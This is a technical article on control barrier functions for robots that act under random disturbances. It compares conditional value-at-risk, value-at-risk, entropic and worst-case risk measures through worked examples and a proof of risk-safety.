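# Barrier functions built on conditional value-at-risk and other risk measures

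## Barrier functions, random next states and the tail of outcomes

A control barrier function is used to keep a machine, usually a robot or a vehicle, out of states that its designer regards as unsafe. The function gives each state a score, which is zero or more if the state is safe and negative otherwise. A larger score means a larger safety margin. If the controller never lets the score drop too fast, the machine stays in the safe states. *Control Barrier Functions*, by Ames, Coogan and colleagues, surveys the theory and its uses in robotics, where engineers typically build this rule into an optimisation problem that the controller re-solves at each moment.

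The basic rule assumes that the controller can predict the next state. Real robots slip, misjudge distances and meet people who change direction, so the next state and its score are partly random. A rule about the score then needs one number to summarize the possible scores. The average is the obvious choice, and the probability of a negative score is another. Since 2020 some control engineers have instead used measures from finance, mainly conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average score over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of the total.

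### The barrier condition and the safety filter

Time runs in steps. At each step the machine is in a state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The controller chooses an action u from those the hardware allows, a random disturbance w acts on the machine, and the next state, written x⁺, follows from all three:

x⁺ = f(x, u, w)

Here f is the model of the machine's motion. The barrier function h marks out the safe set, which consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0. Suppose for the moment that there is no disturbance. The barrier condition then reads

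h(x⁺) ≥ αh(x)

The retention factor α, a number between 0 and 1, is the minimum fraction of the current barrier value h that must remain at the next step. After k steps, h is therefore at least α^k times its starting value. If h starts at 1 and α is 0.9, for example, h is at least about 0.35 after ten steps. Because this lower bound never falls below zero, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there, as Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*.

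Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall and must stay at least half a metre away. Let h be the distance to the wall minus 0.5, so h is now 1.5. With α = 0.8, the next value of h must be at least 1.2, so the robot can advance by at most 0.3 metres. If it advances that far, the limit on the following step is 0.24 metres, and the limit keeps shrinking as the robot gets closer. Setting α = 0 requires only that the next state be safe, so the robot could cover the whole 1.5 metres in one step. Setting α = 1 forbids the robot from getting any closer.

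Engineers rarely want to design a whole controller around this condition. They usually have one already, the nominal controller, which does the job well and may take no account of safety. A safety filter sits behind it and corrects its proposals. If the nominal controller proposes the action u_nom, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the allowed actions u, subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ αh(x)

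If the nominal controller proposes a step of 0.2 metres towards the wall, the filter passes it on unchanged. If it proposes 0.5 metres, the filter returns 0.3 metres. The filter is called feasible when at least one allowed action satisfies the condition; otherwise it has no answer. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, developed the discrete-time version and applied it to a walking robot. They found that the filter becomes a general nonlinear program, whereas the continuous-time version gives a quadratic program, which is much easier to solve.

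### When the next barrier value is random

On a slippery floor, each stride leaves the robot w metres further from the wall than planned, or nearer if w is negative. In this example, w is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so the next barrier value is 1.5 − u + w. The controller has the exact current value but only a distribution for the next one, and the mean of that distribution depends on u. The condition h(x⁺) ≥ 1.2 holds for some slips and fails for others, so it has no definite truth value without a measure of risk. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) describes the controller's task as choosing an action that makes the random h(x⁺) acceptable under such a measure.

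If the slip is normally distributed, no action can satisfy the barrier condition for every possible slip, because a normal distribution has no largest value. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give a simpler example in which no action guarantees safety. A point moves on a line and must stay within distance 1 of the origin. Its next position is u + w, where u is the action and w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best action is always u = 0, and even then the point has a more than 30 per cent chance of leaving the safe set at each step. The chance that it stays inside for ten steps in a row is about 2 per cent.

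When the disturbance has a limit, planning for the worst case is possible but often too cautious to be useful. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car required never to crash would never leave the garage.

The mean is the mildest summary, and it turns the condition into E[h(x⁺)] ≥ αh(x), where E is the average over the disturbance. For the robot on the slippery floor, the limit is u ≤ 0.3, the same as on a dry floor, because slips in the two directions cancel. With a curved barrier function, the noise changes the result. If h(x) = 1 − x² and the next position has variance σ², the mean of h is σ² lower than h at the mean position, so a filter that ignores the noise overestimates safety. Cosner and colleagues (2023) correct for this gap, and *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) does the same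 with a constant safety margin, so the mean-based condition is still in use.

Critics think the mean condition is the wrong target. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, object that average safety is meaningful only over many runs, whereas a robot can fall on a single run. The objection is fair but slightly overstated, because the mean condition also limits the probability of leaving the safe set on a single run. If h can never exceed some value B, the probability of leaving within K steps is at most 1 − α^K h(x₀)/B, where x₀ is the starting state. Cosner and colleagues (2024) restate this bound from earlier work. It is often weak, since even a machine that starts with h(x₀) = B has a bound of 63 per cent after 100 steps when α = 0.99.

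A chance constraint requires that h(x⁺) ≥ αh(x) hold with probability at least 1 − β, for some small β such as 0.05 or 0.1. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) instead sets the target for a whole run, by capping the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. The one-step constraint is equivalent to VaR_β(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x). Here VaR_β, the value-at-risk at level β, is the β-quantile of the distribution of h(x⁺), the value that separates the worst β fraction of outcomes from the rest.

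VaR marks the edge of the bad tail and is blind to what lies beyond it. CVaR at level β is the average of that tail, the mean of the worst β fraction of next barrier values. Majumdar and Pavone describe it as a measure of "how bad is bad". At β = 1 the tail is the whole distribution and CVaR equals the mean. As β shrinks towards zero CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome, so a single dial runs from indifference to risk to extreme caution. The barrier condition becomes

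CVaR_β(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x)

and the filter is the same as before with this constraint in place of the old one.

Higher barrier values are better, as with rewards, so the dangerous outcomes lie in the lower tail. Finance texts work with losses, which puts the dangerous outcomes in the upper tail. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) use β for a confidence level and average the losses above the matching quantile. Their β is commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and a value of 0.95 corresponds to a tail level of 0.05. From here on, β is the size of the lower tail, and a small β is cautious.

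If the noise on the slippery floor is normal, VaR and CVaR each equal the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. At β = 0.1 the multiple is 1.28 for VaR and 1.75 for CVaR, so the chance constraint limits the stride to about 17 centimetres and the CVaR condition limits it to about 12. A chance constraint with β near 0.04 would also give 12. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove a similar result for investments, that minimising VaR, CVaR or variance leads to the same portfolio when losses are normal, under mild conditions. An engineer who trusts a normal model of the noise therefore gains little from CVaR beyond a different way of setting the margin. The two measures differ more when the bad outcomes are rare and much worse than the typical ones.

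### Two actions with the same probability of failure

Suppose the filter has to judge two actions. Action A leads to a barrier value of 1 with probability 0.95 and to −0.1, slightly outside the safe set, with probability 0.05. Action B usually leads to a higher value, 1.2, but leads to −2 when it fails.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier value, probability 0.95 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Barrier value, probability 0.05 | −0.1 | −2 |
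| Mean | 0.945 | 1.04 |
| Probability of a negative value | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| VaR at β = 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| CVaR at β = 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.4 |

B has the better mean. A chance constraint on leaving the safe set accepts both actions if the permitted probability of failure is at least 5 per cent and rejects both otherwise. VaR at β = 0.1 also favours B, because the failures fill only half of the worst tenth of outcomes and the quantile is therefore the good outcome. Changing B's −2 to −200 would alter neither its violation probability nor its VaR.

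CVaR distinguishes A from B. The worst tenth of A's outcomes is 5 per cent at −0.1 and 5 per cent at 1, which average 0.45. For B, it is 5 per cent at −2 and 5 per cent at 1.2, which average −0.4. If the current barrier value is 0.5 and α is 0.8, the CVaR of the next value must be at least 0.4, so A passes and B fails.

Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One controller incurs a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other incurs a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. The second controller is better by 0.01 under VaR with a tail of 0.3, but the first is better under CVaR.

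Whether the actions in the table pass depends on β. At β = 0.05 the tail contains only failures, so CVaR is −0.1 for A and −2 for B, and the filter must reject both. If they are the only actions available, the filter is no longer feasible. At β = 0.2 the tail includes enough good outcomes to raise B's CVaR to exactly 0.4, so B passes too.

The case for CVaR over a chance constraint also depends on what −2 means. It is strong where harm grows with the depth of the violation, and weak elsewhere. If h records only whether a collision occurs, a more negative value is no worse, and Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for such yes-or-no events. Their own argument starts from costs in money, where a cost ten times larger is ten times as bad. A barrier function often measures a distance instead. Its designer may have chosen carefully where it crosses zero but given little thought to its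 values below zero, which are the values CVaR averages.

Ahmadi and colleagues, and later Singletary and colleagues, describe CVaR as the expected value of h given that h is no greater than its VaR. This description works for smooth distributions but can fail for discrete ones, although both papers assume a finite list of disturbances. In the example, A's VaR at β = 0.1 is 1 and every outcome is no greater than 1, so the description gives the ordinary mean, 0.945. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, state the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the outcomes beyond it. For A, the two weights are one half each.

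Ahmadi and colleagues print the optimisation formula for the CVaR of the upper tail, although their text and figure concern the lower tail. Applied to B as printed, the formula would return 1.2, the average of the best tenth of outcomes, and B would pass. Singletary and colleagues print the formula with the correct signs.

### From bank capital to walking robots

The theory behind these measures began in finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure ought to have and called measures with all four "coherent". Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit them with starting the axiomatic study of risk measures. CVaR is coherent, but VaR, which was very popular at the time, is not, because the VaR of two portfolios combined can exceed the sum of their separate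 VaRs.

CVaR is also convenient to compute. In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published a method in the *Journal of Risk* that minimises CVaR and finds VaR at the same time, often by linear programming. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions with jumps, which any finite list of scenarios produces. Majumdar and Pavone report that by 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had changed its guidelines for market risk from VaR to CVaR.

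Majumdar and Pavone applied the argument to robots in 2017. They imagined an agency that asks each robot's owner for a deposit large enough to cover the damage the robot might do, and considered what rules a sensible agency would follow in setting the amount. The mean, the worst case and CVaR all satisfy these rules, but VaR and the popular combination of mean and variance do not.

Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames combined this line of work with barrier functions in November 2020. They stated the CVaR condition and the filter given above, proved that the condition keeps the system safe under a definition of safety that applies CVaR step after step, and tested the filter on a model of a two-legged robot walking around obstacles. The journal version, *Risk-Averse Control via CVaR Barrier Functions*, followed in June 2021. A year later, Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames replaced CVaR in the condition with an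 arbitrary coherent risk measure, leaving the choice of measure to the engineer.

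## Choosing a risk measure

An engineer can choose among six main risk measures. In the formulas below, X is the random next barrier value h(x⁺), and ρ(X) is the single number that replaces it in the barrier condition. The mean and the worst case have no parameters, while each of the other four has one, β or θ, that sets how cautious the filter is.

| Measure | ρ(X) | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] | none |
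| Value-at-risk (VaR) | the β-quantile of X | β |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | highest value over t of t − E[max(t − X, 0)]/β | β |
| Entropic risk | −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)] | θ > 0 |
| Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) | highest value over θ > 0 of −(1/θ) log(E[exp(−θX)]/β) | β |
| Worst case | lowest possible value of X | none |

The expression for CVaR equals the average of the worst β fraction of outcomes. The maximizing t is the VaR, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below the VaR, divided by β.

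Entropic risk is an exponential average in which low barrier values dominate, because exp(−θX) grows quickly as X falls. Their influence increases with θ, so the result is close to the mean when θ is near zero and close to the worst case when θ is very large. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of risk measures in planning and control, traces the use of entropic risk in control to a 1972 study by Howard and Matheson. Amir Ahmadi-Javid presented EVaR in *Entropic Value‐at‐Risk* (2012). EVaR is the highest value, over all θ, of the entropic risk minus log(1/β)/θ, so the user sets β and never has to choose θ.

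Akella and colleagues define every risk measure for costs, but their barrier condition applies the same ρ directly to h. With their formula for CVaR, the condition as printed would average the best barrier values, as the formula printed by Ahmadi and colleagues does. Applying the cost version to −h and then changing the sign of the result corrects this.

### The four axioms for a robot

Artzner and colleagues wrote their axioms of coherence with money in mind, but each has a meaning for a robot.

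Monotonicity requires that if X ≤ Y for every possible disturbance, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). If one action leaves the robot at least as far from the wall as another under every possible slip, the filter should not rate it as riskier. The mean minus one standard deviation violates this requirement. Compare a barrier value that is always 0 with one that is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The second is never worse, but its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so its rating is −0.2, lower than the first's rating of 0.

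Translation means that ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c. If h measures distance to the wall, and the wall is 10 centimetres further away than the map shows, the rating of every action should rise by exactly 10 centimetres.

A risk measure ρ is positively homogeneous if ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0. Multiplying the barrier function h by a positive number does not change the safe set, so a filter should accept the same actions whether it works in centimetres or metres.

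The diversification property is ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Together with positive homogeneity, it implies that ρ(sX + (1 − s)Y) ≥ sρ(X) + (1 − s)ρ(Y) for any share s between 0 and 1, so a mix of two options is never rated worse than the weighted average of their separate ratings. Singletary and colleagues print this inequality the other way round, which is right for costs but false for the lower-tail CVaR they define on the same page.

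The mean, CVaR, EVaR and the worst case satisfy all four axioms, but VaR fails diversification. Suppose an underwater vehicle can use one of two thrusters or split the work evenly between them, and each thruster fails with probability 0.06, independently of the other. With one thruster, the next barrier value is 1 if it works and −1 if it fails. At β = 0.1 the VaR is 1, because the failure probability is below 0.1. With the split, the barrier value is 1 if both work, 0 if one fails and −1 if both fail. The probability of at least one failure is about 0.116, which is above 0.1, so the VaR drops to 0. VaR is therefore worse for the split, even though a single failure now leaves the vehicle on the edge of the safe set instead of deep outside it. CVaR at the same level is better for the split, at about −0.04 compared with −0.2 for one thruster.

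This failure also causes a practical problem. If the barrier condition requires a value of at least 0.4, the VaR filter accepts any division that gives either thruster 70 per cent or more of the work and rejects all others. The acceptable actions then form two separate sets, and a solver that starts in one may never find a better action in the other. With a measure that satisfies the diversification axiom, the acceptable actions form a single convex set whenever h(x⁺) is concave in the action.

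### Entropic risk and the units of h

Entropic risk satisfies monotonicity and translation and favors diversification, but it fails positive homogeneity. The tutorial slides *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) mistakenly list translation as the axiom it violates. Adding c to X multiplies E[exp(−θX)] by exp(−θc), and taking the logarithm and dividing by −θ turns this factor into an added c.

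The earlier example, in which action B has the rare but deep failure, illustrates the missing axiom. At θ = 1 the entropic risk is about 0.90 for A and 0.42 for B, so both meet the required 0.4. At θ = 3 the values are about 0.72 and −1.00, so the filter rejects B. If h is instead multiplied by 3 with θ kept at 1, the safe set is unchanged and the required value rises to 1.2, but B's entropic risk falls to about −3.0 and the filter again rejects it. Multiplying h by 3 has the same effect on the decision as tripling θ.

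For normally distributed barrier values, entropic risk is the mean minus θ times half the variance. The robot on the slippery floor, whose slips have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, loses half a centimetre of its 30-centimetre stride at θ = 1 if h is in metres. If the engineer switches to centimetres and forgets to change θ, the variance becomes 100 and the deduction becomes 50 centimetres, so the filter makes the robot step back 20 centimetres. Because θ has units of one over h, the engineer must convert it whenever the units of h change. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, nevertheless build a barrier condition on entropic risk, and value θ as a way to tune the filter's aversion to uncertainty.

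### Coherent measures as pessimistic means

Every coherent risk measure is a mean in disguise. There is always a set 𝒬 of probability distributions such that

ρ(X) = lowest value of E_Q[X] over all Q in 𝒬

where E_Q is the mean under the distribution Q. The filter behaves as if an adversary could reweight the possible disturbances within fixed limits and always chose the most harmful weights. Mathematicians call this the dual representation, and the measures differ only in how far the reweighting may go. For the mean, 𝒬 contains only the original distribution P. For the worst case, it contains every distribution over the outcomes that P allows.

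Under CVaR, the adversary can multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/β. At β = 0.1, it can raise the chance that action B fails from 5 per cent to at most 50 per cent. The mean is then 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.4, which matches the CVaR found earlier by averaging the worst tenth of outcomes. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh use a smaller example, with three equally likely rewards of 10, 5 and 2 and β = 1/2. Each probability can rise from 1/3 to at most 2/3, so the adversary puts 2/3 on the reward of 2 and 1/3 on 5, which gives a CVaR of 3.

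EVaR limits the total distortion, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average under Q of log(Q/P), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. 𝒬 contains every distribution whose divergence from P is at most log(1/β). Entropic risk has no such set, because it is not coherent. It equals the minimum, over all Q, of E_Q[X] plus the divergence divided by θ, so it penalizes distortion without limiting it. The penalty does not scale with h, which is why the units of h matter.

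In the dual view, β also sets how much error in the assumed probabilities the measure allows for, since reweighting can raise each probability by a factor of up to 1/β. An engineer who believes that a slip has probability 1 per cent, but thinks it could be as high as 10 per cent, can cover that error by setting β = 0.1. Reweighting cannot give probability to an event that had none, so if the list of disturbances leaves out a patch of oil, all six measures leave it out too.

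### EVaR is the most cautious at equal β

At the same β, EVaR ≤ CVaR ≤ VaR. The second inequality holds because CVaR is an average of values no higher than the VaR. The first follows from the dual view, where CVaR allows only reweightings that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/β. For these, log(Q/P) is at most log(1/β) everywhere, and so is its average, which means EVaR allows them too. The lowest mean over EVaR's larger set cannot be higher than the lowest mean over CVaR's. An action that passes with EVaR therefore also passes with CVaR and VaR. The ordinary mean can be above or below VaR. For action A at β = 0.1, it is below.

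EVaR is also directly linked to VaR, which explains its name. The Chernoff inequality bounds the probability that X ≤ t by exp(θt) E[exp(−θX)] for any θ > 0. Setting this bound equal to β and solving for t gives a level below which X falls with probability at most β. EVaR is the highest such level over all θ > 0. *Entropic Value‐at‐Risk* calls it the "tightest possible upper bound" that the inequality yields for VaR and CVaR when X is a cost.

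The gap between EVaR and CVaR can be large. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) gives EVaR for normal noise as the mean minus √(2 log(1/β)) standard deviations. At β = 0.1 the multiple is 2.15, so the robot on the slippery floor may advance about 9 centimetres, against 12 under CVaR and 17 under VaR. The difference is greater for the two actions. EVaR at β = 0.1 allows B's chance of failure to rise from 5 to about 89 per cent, which gives roughly 0.03 for A and −1.63 for B, and the filter rejects both. The filter accepts A and rejects B when β is between about 0.38 and 0.80 under EVaR, or between about 0.09 and 0.20 under CVaR. Switching between the measures without adjusting β therefore changes how cautious the filter is.

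This complicates the experimental comparison in Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick's *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020). They used model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and replans at each step, to steer a simulated point past an obstacle with two possible positions, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The collision rates over 100 runs per setting were as follows.

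| Tail level β | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with EVaR | 0% | 0% | 6% | 3% | 66% |
| Collisions with CVaR | 7% | 17% | 17% | 14% | 74% |

The EVaR planner had fewer collisions at every level, as expected of a more cautious measure at the same β. The table does not give the paths' lengths or objective values, so we cannot tell whether a CVaR planner with a smaller β would have done as well. In the first column, where β = 0.1, the gap between 0 and 7 per cent must have a cause other than the choice of measure. There are only two obstacle positions, and the rarer has probability 0.25, so at this β both measures put all the weight on the worse position, equal the worst case and give the same constraints. The gap may be due to chance or to the solver, which finds only locally optimal paths.

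*Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2022) extended the planner to other coherent measures. In the survey by Akella and colleagues, only planners of this kind use EVaR, while the barrier filters use CVaR or a general coherent measure. The condition of Singletary and colleagues covers EVaR in principle, since EVaR is coherent.

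Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti criticize CVaR for ignoring everything outside the tail. If two actions share the same worst tenth of outcomes and one is better in the other nine tenths, CVaR at β = 0.1 rates them equally, whereas EVaR can rate them differently. This is a defect for an investor, but it matters less in a safety filter, because the nominal controller is already designed to produce good typical outcomes and the filter only has to limit the bad ones. In their survey, Akella and colleagues define a tail risk measure as one that depends only on the tail, but they list EVaR among the three leading examples even though it depends on the whole distribution.

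### What speaks for each measure

CVaR's parameter, β, is the easiest to explain. A safety officer can understand "the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes", and the phrase keeps its meaning when the units or the noise change. EVaR's parameter is also written β, but EVaR does not average a particular fraction of outcomes. The entropic risk parameter, θ, has no natural scale. It would have to be about 35 per metre to match the 12-centimetre stride that CVaR allows at β = 0.1. That value would no longer match on a different floor, because CVaR's deduction grows with the standard deviation of the slip, while the entropic deduction grows with the variance.

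The entropic measures have the advantage of being smooth. CVaR has kinks where an outcome enters or leaves the tail, and the usual method for handling them adds a variable and a constraint for every sampled disturbance. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti show that portfolio selection with EVaR becomes a smooth convex problem whose size does not depend on the number of samples. In their tests, the two approaches took similar time with few samples, but EVaR was faster with more. A filter that uses a few dozen disturbances per step would probably benefit little.

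Entropic risk also has an advantage over CVaR for sequential decisions, because applying it step by step gives the same number as applying it once to the final outcome. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh show how CVaR lacks this property with the example of a driver considering an insurance contract whose price depends on a driving test. Before the test, the contract has a CVaR of −10 dollars at β = 2/3, worse than a plain policy that costs 9 dollars. After the test, its CVaR is −7.5 dollars whether the driver passed or failed. By CVaR, the driver should therefore refuse the contract before the test but prefer it afterwards.

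The entropic measures can be unusable when the noise has heavy tails. Entropic risk is finite only if E[exp(−θX)] is finite, so the probability of very low barrier values must shrink at least exponentially fast. If the slips follow a Student t distribution, which statisticians often use for data with outliers, EVaR is minus infinity, as is entropic risk for every θ, so no action can pass. CVaR needs only a finite mean. Laplace noise has tails that shrink exponentially, so entropic risk is finite only when θ is small enough. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, θ must be below about 14, so the setting of 35 cannot be used. EVaR remains finite for Laplace noise, and *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* gives an explicit formula for it, along with formulas for the gamma, Poisson and several other distributions.

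Even if the infinity is an artefact of the model, because real slips have some physical limit, a milder problem remains. An entropic estimate from a finite sample may depend almost entirely on the single worst sample. The estimate is also always finite, even when the true value is infinite, so an engineer could run such a filter for a long time without noticing the problem. CVaR at β = 0.05 with 1,000 samples averages the worst 50, which makes it less dependent on any one sample but still sensitive to rare events. In another of Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's examples, an accident with a probability of 0.5 per cent costs 10,000 dollars. Raising that cost to a million dollars moves the CVaR at β = 0.05 from −3,250 to −102,250 dollars.

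The measures also differ in what the engineer must know about the noise. The worst case requires only a list or range of possible disturbances, not their probabilities. The mean requires only the average disturbance if the barrier value is linear in the noise. CVaR, EVaR and entropic risk depend on how likely the rare outcomes are, which is usually the hardest part to estimate from data. One response is to take the lowest CVaR over a set of plausible distributions, as Kishida (2023) does for linear systems using only an estimated mean and covariance.

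Using only the mean and standard deviation of the noise makes the constraint much more conservative. If the slips of the robot on the slippery floor have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the worst distribution with those values at β = 0.1 puts a tenth of the probability three standard deviations below the mean. The deduction is then 30 centimetres, and the robot may not step forward at all. The choice between VaR and CVaR also loses its importance in this setting. *A Risk-Aware Control* (2023) notes that when the barrier value is quadratic in the noise, for example, requiring the CVaR condition for every distribution in the set is equivalent to requiring the chance constraint for every one of them.

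## Stating the barrier condition and proving what it gives

Whichever measure ρ the engineer picks, it enters the barrier condition in the same place:

ρ(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x) for every state x

Ahmadi and colleagues call h a CVaR barrier function if it satisfies this condition with ρ = CVaR_β for some constant α between 0 and 1. Singletary and colleagues allow any coherent ρ and call h a risk control barrier function. At every state, the controller must have an allowed action that satisfies the inequality, and must take one. Whenever a safety filter is feasible, it takes such an action.

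Both papers assume a finite list of disturbances whose probabilities are the same at every step and independent of the past. Their main theorem only requires the filter to evaluate ρ with the correct distribution of the noise given everything that has happened so far. For example, if gusts of wind tend to last several steps, the state has to include the current wind speed.

### Nested risk

The condition limits what can happen in one step, but a robot takes thousands. Two steps ahead, the barrier value h(x₂) depends on two slips. One way to rate it is to apply ρ once to the whole distribution of h(x₂). Ahmadi and colleagues, and Singletary and colleagues after them, work backwards instead. For each state x₁ that could come next, they apply ρ to h(x₂) as it would look from x₁. The result is one number per possible x₁, and because x₁ is itself random, they apply ρ again to those numbers. Repeating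 this for t steps gives the nested risk of h(x_t):

ρ₀(ρ₁(… ρ_{t−1}(h(x_t)) …))

Here ρ_s is ρ conditional on the state at time s. Finance uses the same construction, and *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance* (2020) defines nested risk measures as compositions of conditional ones.

Suppose h starts at 2 and rises or falls by 1 at each step with equal probability, and let ρ be CVaR at β = 0.5, which for two equally likely outcomes is the worse one. The worse next value is 2 from h = 3 and 0 from h = 1, so the nested CVaR after two steps is the worse of these, 0. Applying CVaR once to h(x₂), which is 4, 2 or 0 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, gives 1.

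Nesting is more cautious here because it takes the bad half of the bad half, but it can also be less cautious. In Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's insurance example, the contract's nested CVaR is −7.5 dollars, less severe than the −10 dollars from applying CVaR once. Nesting does ensure consistency over time, meaning that if one option looks at least as good as another from every possible next state, it also looks at least as good now.

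A system is risk-safe if the nested risk of h(x_t) is zero or more at every time t. Ahmadi and colleagues introduced the definition for CVaR, and Singletary and colleagues extended it to coherent measures. The nested risk of h(x_t) does not include the barrier's values at earlier times. If ρ is the mean, nesting changes nothing, and risk-safety means that h(x_t) is non-negative on average at every t. For the other measures, risk-safety is less directly related to the probability of leaving the safe set.

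### The proof

If the barrier condition holds at every state, the nested risk of h(x_t) is at least α^t h(x₀). A machine that starts in the safe set has h(x₀) ≥ 0, so it is risk-safe.

For a single step, this is just the barrier condition at x₀. For two steps, the argument has four lines.

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ₁(h(x₂)) ≥ αh(x₁) | barrier condition at x₁ |
| 2 | ρ₀(ρ₁(h(x₂))) ≥ ρ₀(αh(x₁)) | monotonicity |
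| 3 | ρ₀(αh(x₁)) = αρ₀(h(x₁)) | positive homogeneity |
| 4 | αρ₀(h(x₁)) ≥ α²h(x₀) | barrier condition at x₀, multiplied by α |

Monotonicity applies in line 2 because line 1 holds for every x₁ that the noise can produce.

The bound for longer runs follows by induction. Suppose it holds for t − 1 steps from any starting state. Then the nested risk of h(x_t), as seen from x₁, is at least α^(t−1) h(x₁). Applying ρ₀ to both sides preserves the inequality by monotonicity, and the right side becomes α^(t−1) ρ₀(h(x₁)) by positive homogeneity. The barrier condition at x₀ gives ρ₀(h(x₁)) ≥ α h(x₀), so the nested risk of h(x_t), as seen from x₀, is at least α^t h(x₀).

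Singletary and colleagues print the diversification inequality the wrong way round, but this does not affect the theorem, because the proof uses neither translation nor diversification. The proof also covers VaR, which is not coherent but is monotone and positively homogeneous. A filter that enforces the one-step chance constraint at every state keeps the nested VaR non-negative in the same way, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer CVaR to VaR. The proof does need monotonicity, and it fails at line 2 for the mean minus one standard deviation, which is positively homogeneous but not monotone.

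Singletary and colleagues also allow α to be a function instead of a constant, so that the required value is α(h(x)). The function must be increasing and convex, with α(0) = 0 and α(r) < r for every r > 0. Line 3 then becomes ρ₀(α(h(x₁))) ≥ α(ρ₀(h(x₁))), a version of Jensen's inequality for risk measures. Convexity limits how useful this option is, because it means the share α(r)/r cannot fall as r grows. The robot must therefore keep the largest share of its margin when it is far from danger and may give up a larger share when it is close, although an engineer would normally want the opposite. Akella and colleagues report that a constant is the most common choice.

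### Unsafe states count too

Line 1 of the proof has to hold at every state the noise can produce. These states can include unsafe ones, because CVaR allows some outcomes with a negative barrier value. Both papers therefore impose the condition on the whole state space.

A system can satisfy the condition at every safe state it visits and still not be risk-safe. Suppose a delivery robot near the top of a staircase has h = 1, with β = 0.5 and α = 0.8. With probability 0.9 its next barrier value is 2, and it can stay at 2 from then on. With probability 0.1 a wheel goes over the edge and the value is −1, and one step later the robot is at the bottom with h = −100. The condition holds at the start, because the worst half of outcomes averages 1.4 and the requirement is 0.8. It also holds at h = 2. It fails only at the unsafe state h = −1, where the next value should be at least −0.8 but is −100.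 The nested CVaR over two steps from the start is (0.1 × (−100) + 0.4 × 2) / 0.5 = −18.4, so the robot is not risk-safe.

At an unsafe state h(x) is negative, so αh(x) is closer to zero than h(x). The condition therefore requires the controller to recover, at least as measured by ρ. This is reasonable for violations the machine can undo, such as coming within half a metre of a person, but it is a problem for collisions. A robot that breaks at h = −1 and stays there violates the condition for every α below 1, because no action can raise h to −α. Normally distributed slips add to the problem because they can carry the robot arbitrarily far into the unsafe set, and the controller must be able to start recovering from every state they reach. Only the worst case, among the measures in the earlier table, avoids the problem. If the worst possible value of h(x⁺) is non-negative at every safe state,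 a robot that starts safe stays safe.

An engineer who uses a non-constant α also has to extend it to negative barrier values, because Akella and colleagues define the allowed functions only for r ≥ 0. Some of these functions have no suitable extension. For example, α(r) = r²/2 for h between 0 and 1 has zero slope at r = 0. Convexity would force the slope to the left of zero to be zero or negative, so the function could not keep increasing. The closest option is to set α(r) = 0 for all negative r, but the controller would then have to bring ρ(h(x⁺)) up to zero in a single step from any unsafe state, however negative h is.

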